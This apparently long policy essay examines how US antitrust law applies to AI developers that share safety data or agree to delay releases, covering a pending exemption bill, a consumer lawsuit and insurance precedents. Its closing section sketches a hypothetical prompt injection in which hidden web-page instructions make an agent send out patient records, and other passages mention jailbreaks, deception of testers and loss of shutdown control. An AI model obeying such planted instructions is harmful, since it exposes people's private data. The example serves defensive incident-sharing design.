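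That may be good for safety, since the first developer has more time for testing. But antitrust law treats the loss of competitive pressure as a harm, so developers can't defend the exchange by saying it eased that pressure. They could instead say that comparing results helped them find flaws they would have missed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* gives this reason for joint testing, which can reveal blind spots unique to one developer.

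Much of that benefit doesn't depend on competitors seeing the results early. An outside tester could examine each model before release and give the results only to its developer. It could then give everyone a description of any test that uncovered a new kind of failure, without naming the model. The developers could also share a model's scores only after its release, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but they would then find flaws later.

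### Agreeing on a safety threshold

Manufacturers often agree on safety standards, and courts usually let them. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), a post on antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp's blog The Monopoly Problem, counts about 600 private standard-setting organizations in the United States. It argues that such an organization would be a better way to make AI safer than a bare agreement to restrain innovation.

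The Supreme Court was once much less tolerant of industry standards. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a company complained that the American Gas Association had refused to approve its gas heater and that utilities wouldn't supply gas for heaters without the association's seal. The Court allowed the claim under what amounted to a per se rule. Today, judges apply the rule of reason to a genuine standard. In *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators, an appeals court held that a company that had failed to get approval had to show that the approving organization discriminated against it, or that the conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive.

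Standards bodies lose this protection when members use them against a competitor. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to stop a fire-safety association from approving plastic ones. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote, and won 394 to 390. The Supreme Court refused to shield the steel pipe makers from antitrust liability. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held an engineers' society liable after people connected with a competitor used the society's name to suggest that a company's boiler safety device was unsafe. An AI standards body could face the same problem if engineers on loan from one developer decided whether another developer's model met its standard.

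Suppose five developers agree that a model must refuse at least 99% of dangerous requests in a shared test. They can still compete to meet the threshold first, since one may take a week and another six months. They can also compete to do better than 99% and advertise the result. They would no longer compete on speed if they agreed that nobody may release a model until all five have passed, or on exceeding the threshold if they agreed to stop at 99%, perhaps to save money.

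Developers could also use a standard to delay deployment by setting a threshold that no one can meet. The Monopoly Problem accepts that members of a standards body may agree not to deploy a product identified as unsafe, and courts would probably allow such an agreement if the threshold rested on evidence about the product. They would be less likely to allow it if the developers chose the length of the delay first and then looked for a test that would take that long to pass.

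The threshold is also safer if developers don't force it on outsiders. For example, some large developers sell cloud computing to smaller ones. If they agreed not to host any model that lacked the group's approval, they would repeat much of the conduct alleged in *Radiant Burners*. An insurer that decided alone not to cover unapproved models would create far less antitrust risk, because it would not be agreeing with a competitor.

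### Agreeing to a coordinated delay

In June 2026, Anthropic's policy institute said that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in the lead. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that an agreement between developers to do this together may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the one most likely to break antitrust law.

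Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes after someone has investigated the problem and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk of a pause depends on what developers promise and to whom. The risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. A formal contract among developers to pause could be illegal per se. Between these, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

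Developers will hesitate to pause unless they know exactly what the others have promised, can check that they are complying, and can punish those who cheat. But the written promises, inspections and penalties that make a pause reliable also give a plaintiff excellent evidence of an agreement.

### Why safety is a weak defense

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from discussing fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work that endangered the public. That could well have been true of some bridges and buildings, but the Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition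 was good for customers, and neither an industry nor a court could make an exception because competition seemed dangerous.

The Court applied the same reasoning in *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which wanted to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court held that the dentists couldn't withhold information from customers on the grounds that customers would use it badly.

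Safety still matters under these decisions, since developers can argue that joint testing gives customers a more reliable model. But they can't expect to win by arguing that they would race each other and cut corners without an agreement. The engineers made essentially that argument, and many arguments for a coordinated delay take the same form.

Felstead sees some room for a different result with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't customers. The Monopoly Problem likewise suggests that a powerful enough threat might overcome courts' dislike of agreements to restrain innovation. Either argument could succeed, but a company's lawyer would have to advise risking triple damages on a position the Supreme Court has rejected twice. The companies would also struggle to prove that they had chosen the right delay for safety and not the most profitable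 one.

### Carmakers that cooperated on cleaner cars

One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Two cases about car pollution show how cooperation on a public problem can delay a solution.

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. In the 1950s, the companies had set up a joint program to develop devices that reduce smog, and they shared patents without charging each other royalties. The government alleged that they had also agreed to install the devices only on dates they set together, so that no company would gain an advantage by installing them first.

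According to the government, the carmakers told California in 1964 that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent suppliers, the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models. If the allegation was true, competition from outside suppliers brought in the controls a year earlier than the carmakers' cooperation would have.

The carmakers settled in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from restraining one another's work on pollution controls and required them to license patents royalty-free. It also stopped them from exchanging confidential information about applied research on the devices. If AI developers used a safety program as cover for a delay, they could similarly lose the right to share even useful technical findings.

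The European case ended in 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel cars between 2009 and 2014. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. All three sold cars that sprayed a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A car with a larger tank can use more AdBlue between refills and so clean its exhaust better. At regular technical meetings, the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and told each other how much AdBlue their cars would use. The Commission found that they had agreed not to compete to clean exhaust better than the law required.

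The companies hadn't fixed a price, and their cars could still meet the legal minimum. But a driver who wanted a car cleaner than the law required had less choice. The Commission had never before punished a cartel formed only to limit technical development.

It accepted some of what the carmakers had done together, telling them that they could standardize the opening through which drivers refill the tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid and develop a software platform for dosing it. AI developers could similarly adopt a common format for incident reports or build shared testing software. But they would take the same risk as the carmakers if they agreed not to build stronger safeguards than regulators required.

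### What legal protection is already available?

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can work together on safety more than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. Three are especially relevant to sharing data, though each has gaps.

Developers could request a business review letter from the Justice Department, as ISO did in 1992, to find out whether it would object to their plans. In 2014, for example, the department said that it didn't intend to challenge TruSTAR, a platform on which companies could share reports of cyber attacks anonymously. An AI developer could propose a very similar platform for reports of jailbreaks.

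The letter offers limited protection because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the department can change its position. It covers only conduct that hasn't started, so developers can't use it to clear a program that is already running. The process can also be slow, and one of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" answers. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

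The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later expanded, also offers protection against private lawsuits. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times its losses.

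The Act's definition of joint research includes experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it fits joint safety evaluations well. Developers could probably also use the Act for two projects that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* describes: pooling computing power for safety tests and jointly building models for use in evaluations. The government publishes a notice naming the participants, which may deter companies that want to keep their work private.

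The protection ends when joint research becomes a joint business decision. It generally doesn't cover agreements about how members sell their own products or agreements that stop members from doing other research. A coordinated delay would probably be unprotected for both reasons. The Act also protects standards organizations that follow open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that participate in those organizations. If developers used such an organization to keep out a competitor, the organization might owe only the competitor's actual damages, while the developers might owe three times that amount.

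The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts some exchanges completely. Companies may give each other "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption covers information such as security flaws and ways around a security control, but not price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition.

The Act covers some AI risks more clearly than others. An attempt to steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) is clearly a cybersecurity threat. A jailbreak could count as a way to defeat a security control, though Congress was thinking about attacks on computer systems, not chatbots giving dangerous advice. A model that deceives its testers without attacking any system probably falls outside the Act. Some distillation may also fall outside it, because the Act excludes conduct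 that only violates a consumer service's terms of use.

The Act also has an expiry date, so a permanent pool would need more dependable protection. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November, then extended it in early 2026 to September 30, 2026. Warnings sent after that date are protected only if Congress has renewed the Act again, though earlier warnings keep their protection.

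### The missing guidelines

The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, saying the guidelines no longer reflected current law and technology. They advised companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, partly because the agencies had no replacement.

The withdrawal didn't change the law, but it probably hurt small developers most, because following a published checklist costs them less than paying a lawyer to analyze *Todd v. Exxon*.

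In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should say. Felstead reports that several responses asked for protection for AI safety work. He wants the agencies to explain when a court could judge a pause under the rule of reason. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. In November, most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance.

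New guidelines could help most with evaluation data, where small differences in timing and detail change the antitrust risk. Developers need less help with ordinary jailbreak warnings, because the case that sharing them is legal is already strong. Guidelines couldn't protect developers from private lawsuits over a coordinated delay.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, alleging that the companies had already agreed to a delay. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

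The alleged pact centers on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs say the coordination began earlier, and point to a July statement by senior employees of several developers about the pressure not to slow down alone.

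The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and contains no leaked emails or minutes of secret meetings. The confirmation was OpenAI's statement that it had already been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they accept that any developer may decide by itself to slow down.

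Their theory of harm treats slower progress as a cut in output. A subscriber pays for a service that normally improves during the year, so if the companies agree to improve it more slowly, the subscriber gets less for the same money. The theory is unusual but sensible, since customers can lose as much from a delayed product as from a higher price. The government made a similar argument against the American carmakers.

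It will be harder to prove that the companies agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an antitrust complaint can't rest only on companies acting alike, because each may have made the same decision independently. A plaintiff needs facts that suggest an agreement. A company can praise a competitor's essay without promising to follow it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", but that work could as easily be improving safety tests as delaying a model. The private talks are more useful to plaintiffs because they show that the companies had a chance to agree, though the talks may have concerned only lawful safety work.

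The claim for damages has another weakness. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared, and developers spend months training a new model, so subscribers had hardly had time to receive a worse service. Even if they had sued later, a court would have to compare the models customers got with ones that never existed. The request for an order to stop the alleged agreement avoids some of this difficulty, because the plaintiffs only need to show that the agreement threatens to harm them.

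As of the published reports, all from September 2026, the case was at its first stage and the court had not ruled on whether the complaint was strong enough to proceed. The companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages and records of the safety talks, which would show much more clearly what the companies discussed.

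However the case ends, the complaint gives developers a reason not to ask for legal protection. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and the plaintiffs treat this as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accepted that reasoning, a company could damage its defense by asking for protection. Developers can reduce their legal risk by requesting a business review before they start sharing, and by keeping the people who exchange safety data away from decisions about release dates.

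## Should Congress exempt AI safety cooperation from antitrust law?

Congress has good reasons to protect the sharing of AI safety data, but the main bill before it would also protect agreements to delay AI models, with few checks. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, in July 2026. It covers only serious security risks, so its purpose is much narrower than that of insurers' exemption under the McCarran-Ferguson Act. But no regulator would license or inspect the companies that used it, and the public wouldn't learn which delays they had agreed on.

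Insurers' experience is a reason for antitrust law to treat data sharing differently from joint decisions. Insurers did little harm by pooling data on past losses, but a lot by setting prices and policy terms together. Their history can't show whether a coordinated delay by AI developers might prevent a catastrophe, because insurers' price agreements never had a comparable benefit for outsiders.

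### Sharing information and agreeing to delay

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could give each other information about certain risks or assistance with them, including software, hardware and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce those risks, if they notified the Justice Department first.

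The bill lists six risks. It covers the potential for AI to:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, for example through theft or distillation, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- give substantial help to someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health
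- make it much harder for the people responsible for an AI system to oversee it or shut it down
- improve itself, or other AI, autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be open to unauthorized access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries

Because the bill covers potential harm, it would protect test results and near misses as well as records of actual damage. A developer could tell its competitors that an unreleased model had helped testers design a virus. But most everyday incidents, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, pose none of the bill's six risks. Ordinary antitrust law would still govern much of the data in a pool that included such cases.

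The sponsors took much of their wording from the 2015 cybersecurity law, including a ban on price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of prices. But the older law's ban also covers exchanges of customer lists and plans for future competition, and the bill's doesn't. It's reasonable to leave out customer lists, since developers may need to compare suspicious accounts to catch distillation. Leaving out future plans is riskier, because two developers could tell each other their release dates while comparing alarming test results. They wouldn't have to notify anyone, as long as they could later prove they did it for security.

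The ban also applies only to sharing information and assistance, and the clause on delays has no list of forbidden conduct. An agreement on prices would fall outside that clause because it doesn't limit the release or use of AI. But the clause might protect a boycott, because it covers limits on "artificial intelligence" in general, not just on the companies' own models. Suppose three developers that also sell cloud computing agree not to host a smaller competitor's model, saying it could help someone build a weapon. They could argue that they are limiting a model's deployment to reduce a covered risk. A court might reject that argument, but the bill doesn't expressly rule it out.

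*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the press release announcing the bill, says the bill "explicitly prohibits" price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts. This is misleading about the clause on delays. The release quotes 16 supporters, including Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but neither their quotes nor the list of key provisions mentions delaying a model. The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a way to share information and defend against China, although the clause on delays would change antitrust law far more.

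### What companies would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company that is sued has to prove it qualifies. It must show that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), so the company loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Despite the word "exclusive," the bill allows other motives to account for an "insubstantial part" of what the companies do. Suppose two developers hold back their new models for three months to improve safeguards against biological weapons. They also save money on computing and keep selling their old models. These benefits wouldn't disqualify them, because the exemption depends on the purpose of the delay, not its side effects. But if an executive had written that the delay was welcome because the company was behind schedule,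 a jury might decide that the commercial motive was substantial. The developers could then owe three times their customers' losses.

Making the exemption an affirmative defense would discourage abuse, but it would also give honest companies less certainty than "exemption" suggests. A judge usually can't accept an affirmative defense until the company has presented evidence for it, so plaintiffs would often get to read the company's internal messages first. A cautious lawyer might still advise against a delay. The exemption would work better for a warning about a jailbreak, which has no obvious commercial purpose.

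Companies that receive information must also use it for a security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. For instance, a developer might let its safety staff, but not its product planners, see a competitor's test results. The bill doesn't define reasonable controls, and nobody would routinely inspect them.

The boundary between the bill's two clauses matters for distillation, the bill's main example. Three developers could compare evidence about a suspicious account without notifying anyone. If they agreed to close the account, they would be jointly refusing to serve a customer, and the ban on boycotts might exclude that agreement from the clause on sharing. They would then probably have to treat it as a limit on the use of AI and notify the Justice Department before acting. That could be too slow if the customer opens new accounts every day, unless one notice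 could cover a whole campaign.

### Secret notices and court orders

Before companies begin a coordinated delay, the bill requires them to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The department doesn't have to approve the delay or reply, and the bill sets no limit on how long the delay can last. Companies could start the delay as soon as they had sent the notice, whereas in *Ticor*, the title insurance case, states usually had a fixed period to object before a bureau's rates took effect.

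The department would have to keep the notices secret and could use them only to decide whether to go to court. Some secrecy is sensible, because a notice might describe how to get a model to help with a weapon. But the bill would also hide the companies' names and the length of the delay, which would rarely help an attacker. By contrast, when companies register joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the government publishes their names. Customers could still sue over agreements that don't qualify for the exemption, but that would be hard to do without knowing the agreements exist.

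The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay. If the companies failed to prove their purpose, ordinary antitrust law would apply. Even if they proved it, the attorney general could win by showing that their cooperation was "reasonably likely" to increase the covered risks overall. A delay might increase those risks by letting a less careful Chinese developer take the lead.

However, the attorney general couldn't win just by showing that the delay cost customers too much. The bill would protect a six-month delay that slightly reduced a remote risk but cost customers billions of dollars, as long as the companies' purpose was genuine and the delay didn't increase any covered risk. The department's antitrust lawyers would therefore have to argue about biology and computer security, which they know less about than competition.

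It is also unclear how independent those lawyers would be. According to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the division without a formal announcement.

### Comparing the bill with insurers' exemption

| | Insurers under McCarran-Ferguson | AI companies under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The business of insurance, whatever the insurers' motive | Six security risks, if security is the companies' exclusive purpose |
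| Supervising regulator | State insurance departments, which license and examine advisory organizations | None; the Justice Department receives notices of delays and can sue |
| Forbidden conduct | Boycott, coercion and intimidation | For sharing: price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolization, boycotts, and exchanging prices or costs. For delays: no list |
| Access for outsiders | No rule in the Act, but the model state rating law made bureaus offer rates to all insurers on equal terms | No rule |
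| Public record | No rule in the Act, but state laws typically made insurers or bureaus file their rates | Secret notices of delays; no record of sharing |
| Expiry | None | None |

The bill's exemption is narrower than McCarran-Ferguson's because it depends on motive. A bureau that set high rates to increase its members' profits could still use the McCarran-Ferguson exemption because it was in the business of insurance, whereas AI developers that delayed a model to increase profits would lose their protection.

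The bill is weaker on supervision. Most of the safeguards in insurance came from the states, which licensed the bureaus, reviewed their rates and required them to treat insurers equally. Congress exempted insurance from federal antitrust law only where state regulation replaced it, whereas the bill would exempt AI developers' safety cooperation without any replacement. The states often supervised badly, and the courts usually treated insurance as regulated even if the regulator did not use its powers. But Hunter and other critics could usually find out what a bureau had recommended by reading a filing.

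The bill would also limit state antitrust law, which McCarran-Ferguson left alone. The bill's definition of "antitrust laws", taken from the 2015 cybersecurity law, includes state laws that are consistent with the federal ones. California voters repealed insurers' exemption from state antitrust law in 1988, but the bill would prevent them from doing the same for AI companies. State attorneys general would face the same defense as other plaintiffs. They were among the most active enforcers in insurance, and they brought the *Hartford Fire* case after regulators had approved the disputed policy forms.

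Congress has made the mistake of omitting an expiry date before. In 1945, some senators thought they were voting to exempt insurers from antitrust law only briefly, but health insurers kept the exemption until 2021 and other insurers still have it. A very short term is also a problem because protection can lapse, as it did for several weeks in 2025 under the 2015 cybersecurity law. A term of perhaps seven years would give companies time to build a pool and make them explain later what it had achieved. Europe's exemption for insurers had a fixed term, and regulators let it expire when the industry couldn't show it was still needed.

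### How the bill changed on its way through Congress

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted an early version in June as an addition to a larger bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have given the government more control than the July bill. Companies would have had to notify both the attorney general and the FTC of a delay, and would have lost the exemption if either determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". An agency could therefore have ended the exemption because of harm to competition, which the July bill wouldn't allow if the companies' purpose was genuine.

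The wording on delays also became broader. Latta's version protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for a delay, but it didn't clearly protect an agreement to delay. The July bill does, by letting companies "coordinate or enter into agreements". Other changes made the bill slightly narrower. For example, Latta's version included harm to "national economic security" among the effects of an attack on infrastructure, and the July bill doesn't.

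On July 13, Schiff and Banks filed similar text as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill, according to that day's Congressional Record. It kept Latta's narrower wording on delays but dropped notice to the FTC. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often try to attach measures that might not pass alone. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year.

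POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, reported on September 18 that the House had passed its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's version had failed to reach the floor. Negotiators from the two houses were preparing to combine the House bill with the Senate committee's text, so an amendment in neither version would become law only if the negotiators added it. The bill was apparently still pending in mid-November, since former congressman Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was urging Congress to pass it without measures that would hurt the AI chip industry.

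Schiff and Banks had also introduced their proposal as a separate bill on July 23, and Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, sponsored it in the House. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). Its introduction was the only action on record in late July. No published report shows that Congress had enacted an exemption by early December 2026. If the separate bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

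### The case for an exemption

Supporters argue that companies need to act together faster than antitrust lawyers can advise them. In the Just Security article, members of the Law Reform Institute who advised the bill's sponsors point out that a business review often takes months. Researchers who want to compare notes about a new attack usually have no formal contract, so they can't easily use the protection for joint research either.

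The article's main example is distillation. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped shrink the lead to between four and six. The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in cyber abilities, where closed models led open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, by six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months by mid-2026. These figures show that the problem is urgent, but not how much of it comes from distillation or how much an exemption would help. Even with perfect cooperation, other developers could catch up through their own research.

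Just Security also defends the clause on delays. A recent executive order asks developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Suppose several developers think 90 days would be safer. A developer that waits alone gives its competitors a two-month head start, so each might prefer to wait only if the others do. Antitrust law could stop them from agreeing to wait, and a safety justification probably wouldn't help them in court.

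This is the best argument for allowing joint delays, but the government could solve the same problem by requiring the longer review. A requirement would apply to every developer, including those that would never join a voluntary agreement, and the companies wouldn't have to discuss their plans with each other. The government can also act quickly. The article reports that it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, and that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

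Companies want legal clarity for sharing as well. Google's head of government affairs, John Connell, praised the bill for giving the industry "clear rules of the road" to exchange threat information and work on standards. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that developers lose "the excuse for staying silent" once cooperation carries no legal risk. That argument should appeal even to people who doubt the companies' motives, because if developers still didn't share, the public would know that antitrust law hadn't been the main obstacle. But Congress could find that out by exempting only data sharing.

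### "Moat-digging" and other objections

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and spoke the week after Amodei called for antitrust permission to coordinate a slowdown. The suspicion makes economic sense because regulation and an exemption together could protect the leading companies from new competitors and from one another. Regulation usually costs a small company more in proportion to its size, and an exemption would let large companies stop racing each other.

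Law360 reports that the Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", accusing them of wanting to keep competitors out. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said "We're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He welcomed the way their models kept overtaking each other, which a coordinated delay would interrupt.

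The charge doesn't fit every delay. If only the three leading developers stopped work for six months, smaller competitors would have that time to catch up. The charge is much stronger if the leaders can also hold back outsiders, for instance by refusing to host the outsiders' models. Congress could address most of it by limiting the clause to the companies' own models and extending the ban on boycotts to delays.

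Supporters can also reply that the Schiff-Banks bill isn't the broad exemption the administration criticized. It imposes no new regulations, and small developers could use it too. But its clause on delays would allow the kind of slowdown Amodei proposed, if the companies could link it to one of the six risks. That wouldn't be difficult, because the list includes weapons, loss of control and autonomous improvement, which are the main reasons people give for slowing down.

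Hanley and Rao, of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, want to structure safety talks without an exemption until there is "real leadership" in Washington. The best argument for their approach is that developers can already share a good deal under ordinary antitrust law, as the Frontier Model Forum's members do. Companies don't need an exemption for such talks if they leave out release dates and prices.

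Companies could still have to defend a lawsuit even if their talks were careful. The Forum's members were so cautious that they hadn't discussed how to stop distillation. An exemption for sharing information could make such discussions easier without allowing the companies to agree to slow development.

### Would guidance be enough?

Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain how the law applies. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute have also asked the agencies for guidance on AI security, according to Just Security.

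Guidance is easier to update than a statute. If developers discover a new kind of risk next year, the agencies can add an example in a few months, whereas Congress would have to amend its list of six. Courts would also keep deciding cases under guidance, so companies would gradually learn where the limits are. An exemption can stop this, which is partly why there is so little case law on pooling insurance data.

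An exemption can also make cooperation it doesn't cover look illegal, much as state regulators assume that insurers couldn't share loss data without the insurance exemption. If Congress protected sharing about six AI risks, a cautious lawyer might conclude that sharing reports of bad medical advice was legally risky. The bill could avoid this by stating that conduct outside the exemption is no more suspect than before.

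Just Security answers that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and that Congress still had to pass the cybersecurity law after the agencies issued guidance in 2014. The article concedes that this law may not have changed much about what companies could legally do, but says it made the rules much clearer.

That concession applies well to warnings and incident reports. Sharing them is probably legal already, so guidance and a narrow exemption would differ mainly in how much they reassured lawyers. The difference is much greater for a coordinated delay, because guidance could not legalize an agreement that a court considers illegal per se. Congress would have to decide whether to permit such an agreement.

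### Does insurance support an exemption?

The insurance record is fairly reassuring about sharing data alone, since none of the main disputes since 1945 was about insurers adding up their past losses. Large insurers are the members a pool most needs and the ones that gain least from it, and Danzon warned that they would contribute less if they feared lawsuits. A leading AI developer is in a similar position. Congress can also follow the 2020 health insurance law in listing each protected activity.

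The insurance record gives less reason to expect an exemption to produce much sharing. New York's fire insurers and, later, cyber insurers were largely free to pool their data but kept it to themselves for years. European insurers lost their exemption in 2017, yet at least one major pool was still operating five years later. Exempting safety data would therefore carry little risk but have uncertain benefits. It seems worth trying as long as companies can't use the exemption to exchange release plans.

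The purpose of a joint decision is harder to judge. When reinsurers pressed for narrower liability policies in 1984, they had some good reasons, since courts had made pollution cover unpredictable, but they also wanted better terms for themselves. A court would have struggled to decide whether protecting themselves from ruin was their "exclusive purpose". AI developers' motives for a joint delay would often be just as mixed, because a company can fear that its next model is dangerous and also be relieved that its competitors will wait.

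*Ticor* is a further warning, because officials in four states received the title insurers' rates and did almost nothing with them. The bill would require even less of the Justice Department, which wouldn't have to respond to a notice. Companies could tell customers and courts that the government knew about their delay, even if no official had studied it.

Some insurance history favors limits on competition. After California abolished its minimum rates for workers' compensation in 1995, insurers cut prices so far that about two dozen eventually failed or stopped selling policies. The Merritt Committee had feared something similar in fire insurance. Companies do sometimes compete by taking too much risk, so Anthropic's worry about a "race to the bottom" has some basis, even if it is also convenient for the company.

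But the limit California removed was a minimum rate set by the state, and the usual protection against failing insurers is an official who checks their reserves. Insurers can be solvent without agreeing among themselves. The equivalent for AI would be a public rule that no developer may release a model until it passes certain safety tests. Such a rule would bind companies that refuse to cooperate, so the others wouldn't need to pressure them.

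A public rule takes time to make, and a dangerous discovery might require action sooner. The insurance record also includes no case in which competitors jointly decided to prevent a catastrophe that would have fallen mainly on people who weren't their customers, so we can't use it to rule out that a coordinated delay would sometimes be justified. To allow for that possibility, Congress could let developers jointly stop work on their own models immediately for, say, 30 days. A public official with access to technical experts would have to approve anything longer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent public health requests within seven days, so 30 days should be enough to reach a decision.

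## How could a pool of AI safety data be built?

A workable pool of AI safety data would resemble an emergency warning service more than a rating bureau. Developers would report attacks and failures to an independent organization, which would check the reports, remove commercial details and warn everyone at risk within a day or two. It would also publish statistics, but more slowly and under stricter rules. Each developer would decide for itself how to respond.

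The Frontier Model Forum already does part of what a pool of AI safety data would do, but nobody runs a complete one. The design here is therefore inferred from insurers' history and from reporting systems in aviation, medicine and cyber insurance. The aviation system has the best record of these, but few companies joined when American railroads copied it, and the same could happen with AI developers.

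### Following one report through the pool

Suppose Developer A sells an AI agent that reads web pages and manages customers' files. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them, sending a hospital's patient records to a stranger.

On Monday, A's engineers find the cause and file a report without having to call anyone at a competitor. The form has fields for most of what Trout and colleagues think an incident record should contain: a short summary, the type of system, whether it was already in use, the harm, the causes, and evidence such as edited logs. In the summary, an engineer mentions that the hospital pays $2 million a year and that a new version due in May will fix the problem.

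On Tuesday morning, two of the pool's analysts repeat the attack on a test system to confirm that it works. They ask A's engineers about anything unclear and look for earlier reports of the same event so they don't count it twice. They then delete the price, the release date, and the names of A and the hospital. The pool later destroys its copy of the original report, but A keeps one for auditors.

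By Tuesday afternoon, security teams at the other developers have a warning that explains how the hidden instructions work, how to test for them and how to block them. It contains no advice about whether to keep selling agents. Developer B finds that its own agent is vulnerable and blocks the attack that evening. C's agent ignores the hidden instructions, so C does nothing. D can't find a quick fix and turns off its agent's web browsing for a week.

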